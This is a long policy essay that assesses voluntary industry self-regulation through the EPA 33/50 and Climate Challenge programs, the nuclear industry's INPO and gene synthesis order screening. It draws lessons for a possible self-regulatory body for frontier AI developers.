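To carry out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, starting in 1996. Releases of these two made up about 14 percent of the 1988 total and fell by 86 percent between 1990 and 1995. Releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent in those years and still met the target of a 50 percent cut from 1988 levels, so the ban explains only part of the decline.

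Companies that missed a pledge faced no penalty and could still call themselves participants. EPA could check the results of 779 members that had promised a specific reduction, and 593 of them met their goals. The other 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds from their 1988 releases. They had cut 15 million by 1990, but their releases then rose by 1 percent over the life of the program. These figures are bound to look bad because they cover only companies that missed their goals, and some of those companies may have tried and failed as their production grew.

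### How the comparison group changes the answer

Researchers can't observe what the program's members would have released without it, so they have to estimate its effect by comparing members with another group. Estimates based on EPA's own totals differ greatly depending on the group chosen.

One way to estimate the program's effect is to compare the 17 chemicals it covered with the other toxic chemicals that companies had to report. Releases of the 17 fell by 47 percent between 1990 and 1995, while releases of the others fell by 25 percent. The apparent effect is 22 percentage points, or about 15 without the two banned chemicals. But companies could replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones, which weakens the comparison.

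Non-participating companies are a more natural comparison. Members cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 54.6 percent after 1990, and non-members by 35.8 percent. But the companies that later joined were already cutting faster before the program began. From 1988 to 1990, their releases fell by 10.8 percent a year, compared with 3.6 percent for the rest. From 1990 to 1995, the yearly rates were 14.6 and 8.5 percent. The non-members' rate rose slightly more than the members' did, so by this measure joining made no difference.

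That last comparison isn't decisive either. Two years is a short period for judging a trend. Companies that had already made the easy cuts might also have slowed down without the program, so it may have helped them keep up their pace.

The published studies disagree for similar reasons. (Madhu Khanna, with Damon and Bi, and Neha Khanna, with Vidovic, both studied the program.) The best-known favorable estimate comes from *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon 1999), which examined the US chemical industry. After adjusting for self-selection, the study found that participation led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that members were spending real money, but raised their expected long-run profitability.

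Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industry groups that EPA had invited in 1991. They concluded that the decline between 1991 and 1995 was a trend independent of the program. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, explain that the earlier effect disappeared because Vidovic and Khanna accounted for the reductions each company had made before the program and for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

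Gamper-Rabindran, who later co-wrote the pollution study of Responsible Care, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals in a 2006 reanalysis. According to Bi and Khanna, she found significant reductions in some industries and none in others, and the results also depended on whether the chemicals went into air, water or land. A company could also lower its reported releases by sending more waste to recyclers, because the program's totals didn't include that waste. Bi and Khanna also review a more favorable study by Sam and Innes, which found that participation reduced releases across a broad range of manufacturers and that the effect continued for three years after the program ended.

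Researchers also have to decide who counts as a participant. Most counted every plant of a participating company. Bi and Khanna obtained records for individual plants and found that about 1,270 participating companies owned more than 5,800 plants, of which only 1,033 took part. When they counted only those plants as participants, the annual rate of reduction was 35 percent higher at participating plants than at others. When they counted every plant of a participating company, the gap shrank to about 6 percent, because thousands of plants that had not joined diluted the average. These figures come from a conference draft. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also finds a significantly faster reduction among participants and a weaker effect with company-level data.

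Data on individual plants did not end the dispute. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied only plants whose parent companies had joined, and found that a plant's own participation did not reduce its releases. Comparing plants within participating companies removes the worry that those companies just have greener managers. But the comparison would hide a real effect if a company that joined also cleaned up the plants it had not enrolled. Bi and Khanna's approach could instead overstate the effect, because a company may enroll the plants it already intended to clean up. They use statistical methods to correct for this, but cannot rule it out.

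Comparing participants with non-participants also assumes that the program did not affect non-participants. EPA believed the program had prompted some of them to cut their releases too, in which case all these comparisons underestimate its effect. Non-participants did cut the 17 chemicals faster than companies in general cut other chemicals, which is consistent with EPA's belief, but the ban on two of the 17 would have produced the same pattern. The program probably sped up reductions at some plants and in some industries, but by far less than the headline figure of 55 percent.

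### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

A program for electric utilities provides better evidence on whether it matters when a company joins. In 1993, President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering a cap with tradable permits. Power plants produced about 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide. The utilities' trade associations negotiated a voluntary program, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. The department said publicly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary, and that companies might be able to count their cuts toward any later legal requirement.

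Each utility set its own commitment and reported its progress every year. Utilities could leave at any time, and the department did not penalize those that missed their goals. Participants produced about 60 percent of US utilities' carbon emissions.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) followed 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two helped negotiate the program's terms and joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined.

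The early joiners were under more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on cases before regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the main trade association and to be among the four largest sellers of electricity in their state. Late joiners did not differ significantly from non-participants on any of these measures, but they had invested less in air pollution equipment than either the early joiners or the non-participants. Adverse selection in this program therefore seems to have begun after the launch.

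Early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants did, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all participants. Their own worked example implies a fall of about 70 percent for an early joiner, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Their model adjusts for fuel and equipment but does not subtract each utility's emissions rate before the program began, so some of the early joiners' advantage could predate Climate Challenge.

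Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' behavior symbolic cooperation, meaning that a company signs, gains the respectability of membership and carries on much as before. Among the reasons they suggest for why this appeals most to latecomers is that staying out becomes embarrassing once many companies have joined. Signing was an easy way to avoid the kind of attention Virginia Power received nine months after the ceremony, when a nonprofit group put it on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge.

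A latecomer could also assume that the program would succeed without it. In October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised to cut or offset the equivalent of more than 44 million metric tons of carbon, almost half of the cut the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that joined after that was in the same position as the fifth lab in the ten-lab game, which has no reason to act once four others have.

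The early joiners may have tolerated this for the same reason that Dow and DuPont apparently stayed in Responsible Care. If a prominent utility had left in protest, it might have brought down an agreement that was helping to keep regulation away.

The same pattern appears in other programs. In 33/50, Bi and Khanna found that plants that joined in 1991 made the largest reductions, while those that joined later did not do significantly better than non-participants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite similar behavior in WasteWise, an EPA program to reduce municipal solid waste in which Delmas and Keller (2005) studied free riding. The 33/50 result may instead reflect EPA's decision to invite the largest polluters first, since they had the most to cut. Even so, how a program's founders behave is a poor guide to how later members will, and this applies equally to the early signers of the 2023 White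 House AI pledge.

### Results across many programs

Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programs from 1999 to 2007, using only measured outcomes such as pollution, recycling or time spent in breach of the law. The trade publication Environmental Protection, in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), reported that the results were disappointing. Darnall said this was because some companies took credit for participating without adhering to the goals, and because the goals were often so weak that a company could meet every requirement and still do less than a nonparticipant that had set itself a harder target. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not correct for badly chosen comparison groups in the original studies.

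Morgenstern and Pizer reached a similar judgment from case studies. The book they edited in 2007 covers programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50. According to a summary in the magazine Resources (2007), voluntary efforts can play an important role, but there is no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements, and such programs are hard to justify where the public wants major changes in behavior.

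The best evidence on the other side concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a plant has to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, check its progress and have an outside auditor approve the system. The standard sets no limits on pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US plants that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for self-selection, past emissions and compliance record.

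Auditing may be part of the explanation, since neither 33/50 nor Climate Challenge required it. It can't be all of it, because outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents in Responsible Care. The expense of certification may also matter, since it discourages companies that want only the label. And managers who pay for an auditor may be the ones who would have reduced their plant's pollution anyway, a possibility that no statistical adjustment can fully rule out.

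### What predicts joining

Large companies are more likely to join. In 33/50, 64 percent of the roughly 500 companies with the largest releases signed up, compared with less than 14 percent of the smaller companies that EPA invited. Some of this gap arose because EPA staff followed up more persistently with the large polluters. Of the 2,612 eligible companies that EPA never contacted, only seven joined. About three in ten of the companies that did not join had never received a letter.

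Visibility also matters. Innes and Sam note that earlier studies of 33/50 found green marketing and potential legal liability among the motives for joining. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named large polluters before the program began. The most prominently featured companies went to EPA immediately and pledged to do better.

Past pollution has a less straightforward effect on who joins. Vidovic and Khanna found that 33/50 may have attracted some of the most polluting companies, as adverse selection would predict. But its members had been cutting their releases faster than other companies before they joined, and the early joiners in Climate Challenge had already invested in pollution controls. A company that pollutes heavily but is already improving has the strongest reason to sign, because it can take credit for work it has already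 begun.

Regulatory pressure also raises participation, but its source matters. Utilities joined Climate Challenge early where members of Congress favored environmental laws, but the number of Sierra Club members in a state, a measure of local environmental feeling, had no detectable effect. Khanna and Damon found that chemical companies joined 33/50 partly to avoid the future costs of complying with mandatory rules, which they had good reason to expect because Congress had listed the program's chemicals for regulation in 1990.

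Regulators can also offer too little to attract many participants. Another federal program of the same period, the Early Reductions Program, offered plants six extra years to comply with a new toxic air emissions standard if they cut those emissions by at least 90 percent before EPA proposed it. By September 1994, fewer than 10 percent of eligible plants were taking part, according to GAO. Of the 53 synthetic organic chemical plants that had applied, 33 had withdrawn. Industry representatives told GAO that past emissions were difficult and expensive to document, and that companies did not want to buy costly equipment before they knew what the final rules would require.

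## The US nuclear industry's mutual inspection body

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects US nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. None of the chemical or pollution programs came close to full membership.

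### From Three Mile Island to full membership

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that many in the industry saw by April and May that they needed "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety." In October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. The utilities had formed INPO by December, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The planning therefore began months before the commission reported, when utilities could expect much stricter federal rules.

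Like chemical companies after Bhopal, the utilities shared a reputation. Since 1975, federal law had also required every reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant once the damage exceeded the owner's own insurance. The commentator Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO, but the rule was in force for about four years before Three Mile Island and the utilities set up nothing like INPO in that time. Because they pay only after an accident, the obligation is easy to ignore until one happens.

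Insurance helps explain why no utility stays out of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that a utility must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections inform NEIL's premiums. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get any insurance. Access to insurance is therefore a member-only benefit large enough to remove the temptation to leave. By contrast, a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care lost little more than its trade association's services.

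Members of a mutual insurer share its losses, so they also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Before Three Mile Island, a conventional insurer with outside shareholders covered the utilities' liability to the public, but this did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at solving collective problems, but concedes that nobody can tell how many accidents the older insurer prevented.

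### Inspections and ratings

*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has about 300 employees and about 60 more people on loan from the industry. Its teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and where a struggling plant is likely to cut corners. The teams watch operators and maintenance crews at work, compare their findings with those from earlier visits, and present the results in person to the plant owner's chief executive. In Responsible Care's early years, by contrast, companies graded themselves.

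INPO gives each plant an overall rating. In the 1980s, the scale ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and poorly rated plants were generally inspected again sooner. INPO shares the ratings within the industry but not with the public. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored. An executive at the bottom of the list had to face colleagues whose own businesses depended on his plant's safety.

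INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but the NRC can do both and can also revoke a plant's license. Drawing on later work by Neil Gunningham and Rees, Trout reports the argument that INPO's members keep cooperating partly because the government could always regulate them more heavily.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this pressure works on a company that resists it. Most of the details come from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, on January 11, 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988).

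INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned a year later, earlier than scheduled, and gave the plant INPO's lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and he met privately with him and the chief operating officer in April 1986 after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC, the regulator, also put pressure on the company. It imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for operators' errors and criticized their complacency, and its chairman met the chief executive that November to express concern.

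In October 1986, INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers first told the company's managers about the sleeping, and when that achieved nothing, they reported it to the NRC. INPO had repeatedly identified poor supervision and bad attitudes at the plant, but the engineers, who worked alongside the operators on every shift, exposed the worst of the behavior.

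The chief executive then asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers. They told him and his senior managers that the company was refusing to accept responsibility for what had happened. In August 1987, Pate warned a committee of the board that the recovery plan left the company's management fundamentally unchanged and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The company nevertheless told the NRC in September that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. INPO inspected again that month and restored the lowest rating. When its team presented further criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realized the company had just reorganized.

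In December, the company tried to keep INPO from seeing its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and his staff found seven inches of interview records. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In his January letter, Pate told the board that the problems resulted directly from low standards in the corporate organization and that nobody there appeared to have been held accountable. He asked that every director receive a copy and that the company send or show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, five days after signing the cover letter to the NRC, according to the activist group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Trout says the chief executive lost his job too.

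Trout, citing Rees, describes INPO as having leaked the damaging information to the NRC. The letter shows that Pate acted more openly, asking the company to give the NRC the evidence against its own managers, which it did. INPO may have passed on other material privately, but it did not need to leak this letter.

More than two years of private warnings failed to prevent the shutdown. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no pressure from the insurer. By the time Pate appealed to the board, the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. INPO helped direct the blame at senior managers, which dismissing the operators alone would not have done. But the NRC had also criticized management since 1986 and rejected the company's account of the problem. Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence that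 peer inspection can make a regulator more effective, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one.

### How much safer INPO made the plants

Rees judged INPO a success, and Trout calls it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. According to testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, radiation from a US commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. That period includes the Three Mile Island accident and the decades before INPO, so the record is not evidence of INPO's effect.

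Day-to-day performance provides more data than rare disasters. Federal energy statistics show that US reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the same period. Camacho reports that a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study modeled INPO's influence and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A plant that runs steadily is not necessarily safe, but an emergency shutdown often means that equipment or an operator has failed. Recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place, so members also had a commercial reason to take the institute's advice.

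INPO's additional effect is hard to measure because every US nuclear utility belongs to it. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with similar chemical plants outside the program, but INPO leaves no such comparison group. Comparing plants before and after INPO's founding in 1979 doesn't isolate its effect either, because the NRC tightened its own rules on training and operations after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. In the 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, which made idle reactors more costly to their owners, and companies that specialized in nuclear power bought plants from smaller utilities. Some poorly performing plants also closed, which would have raised average performance even if no remaining plant improved.

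Following poorly rated plants over time would not isolate INPO's effect either. INPO and the NRC tended to worry about the same plants, such as Peach Bottom, and a plant that has an exceptionally bad year will often do better the next year without help. The case for INPO rests mostly on a plausible mechanism and detailed histories, which are good reasons to think it helped but cannot show how much.

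### Who gets to see the ratings

INPO's secrecy can protect its members but harm the public. In January 1986, Peach Bottom's managers knew that their plant had received the worst possible rating, but the people living near it did not. The reactors then ran for most of the next 14 months. Plant owners can also use peer pressure to hide problems. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Because companies in the industry share a reputation, they have reason to hide a competitor's carelessness as well as to correct it.

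INPO's defenders reply that people would tell inspectors much less if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Philadelphia Electric's resistance partly supports them. The company fought to withhold its interview records even from a body that promised confidentiality, and would probably have guarded them more closely from one that published its findings. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), when it allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily.

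Candor with inspectors helps only if someone can act on what they learn. At Peach Bottom, the directors, the insurer and the regulator could all learn of INPO's findings, though the public could not. That protection may be weakening, because the NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified many of the agency's changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But self-regulation works partly because of pressure from the regulator, and some of that pressure is lost if the regulator withdraws.

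### Whether AI developers could form a similar body

At least four conditions helped INPO include every operator. The industry had few companies, no foreign rivals competed for their customers, the government could withdraw their licenses, and an accident at one plant threatened them all.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition on numbers. Developing a frontier model requires hugely expensive equipment and energy, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, so few companies can afford it. But a developer can reach the frontier much faster than a utility can build a reactor, so the companies that need to be members may change from year to year.

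INPO already has trouble with new entrants. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the startups, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most such companies have never built a reactor, so their absence does not yet leave a gap in INPO's coverage of working plants. They may join when they need insurance, since insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

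AI developers differ from nuclear utilities most in how much they compete with each other. In 1979, most US utilities had a local monopoly. A household in Pennsylvania could not buy its electricity from a utility in Ohio or a reactor in France, so utilities could lend each other staff and share methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same users at home and abroad. An engineer on loan from one developer to inspect another would see valuable trade secrets, and a developer that delayed a release after a bad inspection could lose business to a foreign company outside the scheme.

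AI developers also have no equivalent of a reactor's operating license. A government would need some other power to stop a developer, and a peer inspector could not count on that power as Pate could count on the NRC. A developer can also move at least some of its work to a country with looser rules, which a utility cannot do with a reactor.

It is less certain that one accident would threaten every AI developer. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Trout agrees about catastrophes but notes that users can compare the ordinary reliability of different products. After a modest failure, customers might therefore switch to a competitor, which would reward careful developers without any joint effort. Only a severe accident would clearly put all developers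 in the utilities' position, and AI has not had an accident on that scale.

INPO also had the advantage of knowing what to inspect. Its first president, Admiral Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and the industry could draw on the navy's long experience of running reactors. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by leading AI developers, acknowledges that its field is still in the early stages of developing ways to share safety information.

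### Proposals for an AI version

Other industries have considered copying INPO. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission on offshore drilling said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil companies, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

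*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation. It argues that industry bodies can make good use of developers' expertise, and it makes recommendations for both these bodies and national regulators. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of an AI version of INPO but has "a very long way to go."

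Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual that the developers jointly own. The insurer could inspect its members, set conditions for coverage and pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund for its competitors' benefit. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the insurer would review members' incidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though he says it did not finance his 2025 study.

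Inspection by peers could also catch honest mistakes. Trout points out that even if every developer cared only about the public good, each additional developer acting alone would raise the chance that one of them would mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Showing the evidence to others before release would reduce that risk.

Interest in self-regulation grew in the autumn of 2026. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes the largest developers as "hostages of one another" and recommends the nuclear industry's approach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body, but their model is the US body that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top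 AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

Critics doubt that companies will put the public first when they police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues for going further in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. INPO's history gives that objection some support, since the institute has always been backed by a federal regulator. Trout accepts much of the objection. He does not expect developers to form a suitable insurer by themselves, so he wants a legal mandate. Such a law would prevent holdouts, but the insurer would still have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened and find inspectors whom competing developers would trust.

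## Gene synthesis companies that screen orders and those that do not

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that researchers send them. Nearly all customers want the DNA for legitimate research, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Many companies therefore screen orders by comparing each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. If something looks dangerous, an expert reviews the order, and the company may refuse it or report it to the authorities.

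US law restricts who may possess or export the most dangerous sequences, but it does not require companies to screen orders. A gene synthesis company can stay out of its industry's program and remain in business, whereas every US nuclear utility belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Even a very small gene synthesis company can matter a great deal if it stays out.

### How the companies agreed on a standard

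In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) suggests that companies probably took the story as a warning that one misused order would embarrass the whole industry. Chemical makers had learned the same lesson from the Bhopal disaster.

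The companies also worried about badly written laws. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The wording was so broad that companies feared breaking the law by filling an innocent order. Seven of them formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

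A separate group of five German companies drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Expert time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper check that a computer could do alone. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. That November, the same two manufacturers joined Blue Heron Biotechnology, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol was very similar to the German code and also required expert review.

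Members promise to screen every sequence, screen customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant regulations. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from a US engineering biology group. Applicants must show that they can screen, but the consortium does not require retesting. The entry test keeps out companies that want only the reputation that comes with membership. Because new members can already screen when they join, the membership list is weak evidence of how much the consortium changed companies' behavior.

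### What 80 percent of capacity means

The IGSC's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five companies' share of worldwide gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. Bionity's report of the same title (2009) made clear that this was the companies' own estimate. In a later announcement on the industry site SynBioBeta, the consortium said it had "grown to represent approximately 80%" of capacity since 2009, the same share it had claimed at its founding. Outsiders may have grown as fast as members, or nobody may have recalculated the figure.

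About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank. Twenty-three members would be about one in nine of those companies, a very different share from the earlier figure. Both figures can be right if the members are much larger than the rest. Some non-members also screen orders.

The gap matters because customers choose their supplier. Suppose an industry has ten companies. The two largest have 80 percent of the capacity and screen their orders, while the eight small ones do not. A buyer who orders wherever there is capacity has the order screened about 80 percent of the time. One who picks a company at random has it screened 20 percent of the time. A buyer who looks for a supplier that does not screen may never have an order screened.

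If four of the small companies, with half of the remaining capacity, start screening, the first buyer's chance of being screened rises to 90 percent and the second's to 60 percent. The third buyer's chance may still be zero. The consortium's 80 percent figure applies to the first buyer, who is almost always harmless.

Share of output was a better guide to harm in the pollution programs. A company that produced 1 percent of an industry's toxic releases could do roughly 1 percent of the damage, but a DNA supplier with 1 percent of capacity can fill the one order that matters. (Freely downloadable AI models from companies outside a pledge raise the same problem.)

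### Whether partial coverage can deter

IFP argues that one careless supplier does not undo everyone else's work, because the third buyer succeeds only by knowing which companies do not screen. If buyers cannot tell, every order carries a risk of refusal and a report to the police, and some buyers will not try. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one.

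IFP's own modeling suggests that DNA screening needs far wider coverage than stolen-car transmitters do. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent makes almost no difference, and protection improves rapidly only above 50 to 60 percent. A transmitter in a stolen car leads police to the thief and perhaps to a whole gang, but a supplier that never checks its orders produces no warning. The modeling relies on assumptions about how attackers would behave, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

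The paper's goal is for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) repeated this goal in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. The goal is much more demanding than the consortium's 80 percent because it counts companies. In the ten-company example, nine would have to screen.

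Customers can favor companies that screen only if they know which ones do, but a dangerous buyer could use a public list to avoid those companies. IFP therefore advises against such lists. A law requiring every supplier in a country to screen avoids this problem, because a buyer then has to assume that any of them may be checking.

Broad coverage also helps little if the checks are poor. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies, done with industry and governments, support the general finding.

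### Why some companies asked for a law

Comparing sequences is now cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because it takes staff time. In one study that IFP cites, a check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. If a new customer's first order would bring a supplier $15 in profit, the supplier would keep 96 cents after a human check and $13.82 after an AI-assisted one, while a competitor that skips the check would keep the full $15. Suppliers can spread the cost of checking a repeat customer over many orders, so the disadvantage is greatest for those with many small, new customers.

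According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, companies that screen find it harder to compete with those that don't as the price of DNA falls and wages rise. They also get little in return, because the benefit of preventing an attack goes to the public and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, points out that voluntary screening lets each company choose how much of the cost of screening to accept.

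Companies that already pay to screen orders have an obvious reason to want their rivals to do the same. Twist and Ginkgo, two US biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills in Congress, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The industry lobbied in 2006 partly to prevent badly designed rules, but by 2026 some of its leaders were asking for rules that would bind the whole market. The four labs that act in the ten-lab game would likewise gain if a law made the other six act too.

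Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy the screening they need. ARI argues that a uniform standard would guard against capture. Because a law that helps careful companies can also help large ones, the industry's support is weak evidence that a particular bill is well designed. It does, however, undercut the objection that screening is commercially impractical.

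### Reaching holdouts through their customers

A government that pays for much of what suppliers sell can pressure them without regulating them. In 2006, a US advisory board recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen orders. For the next 17 years, the government offered suppliers voluntary guidance instead.

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 called for rules for screening gene synthesis orders, partly because AI might help people design dangerous organisms. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released by the White House science office (OSTP) in April 2024, made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Researchers who took the money would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

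Only suppliers that screen can sell to federally funded customers, and this access is worth more to some suppliers than to others. Suppose screening would cost each of two suppliers $200,000 a year. One earns $500,000 a year from these customers, so it screens. The other earns only $50,000 from them, so it does better by giving them up. The condition therefore leads only the first supplier to screen, and a dangerous buyer can still order from the second.

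US grant rules can affect suppliers in other countries. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants, even though no German authority enforced the rule. This single anecdote does not show how many other suppliers did the same.

The framework's weakness was that suppliers certified themselves. In its one-paragraph *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, Molecular Assemblies "self-attests" that it complies. Biden's order had told federal agencies to develop standards and stress tests, but they had not done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A supplier could therefore gain access to federally funded customers just by attesting that it complied, whether or not it screened.

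The purchasing rule was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen its enforcement. A funding condition cannot cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of US work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The order therefore called for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover that research, a step that ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed.

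### The rules in late 2026

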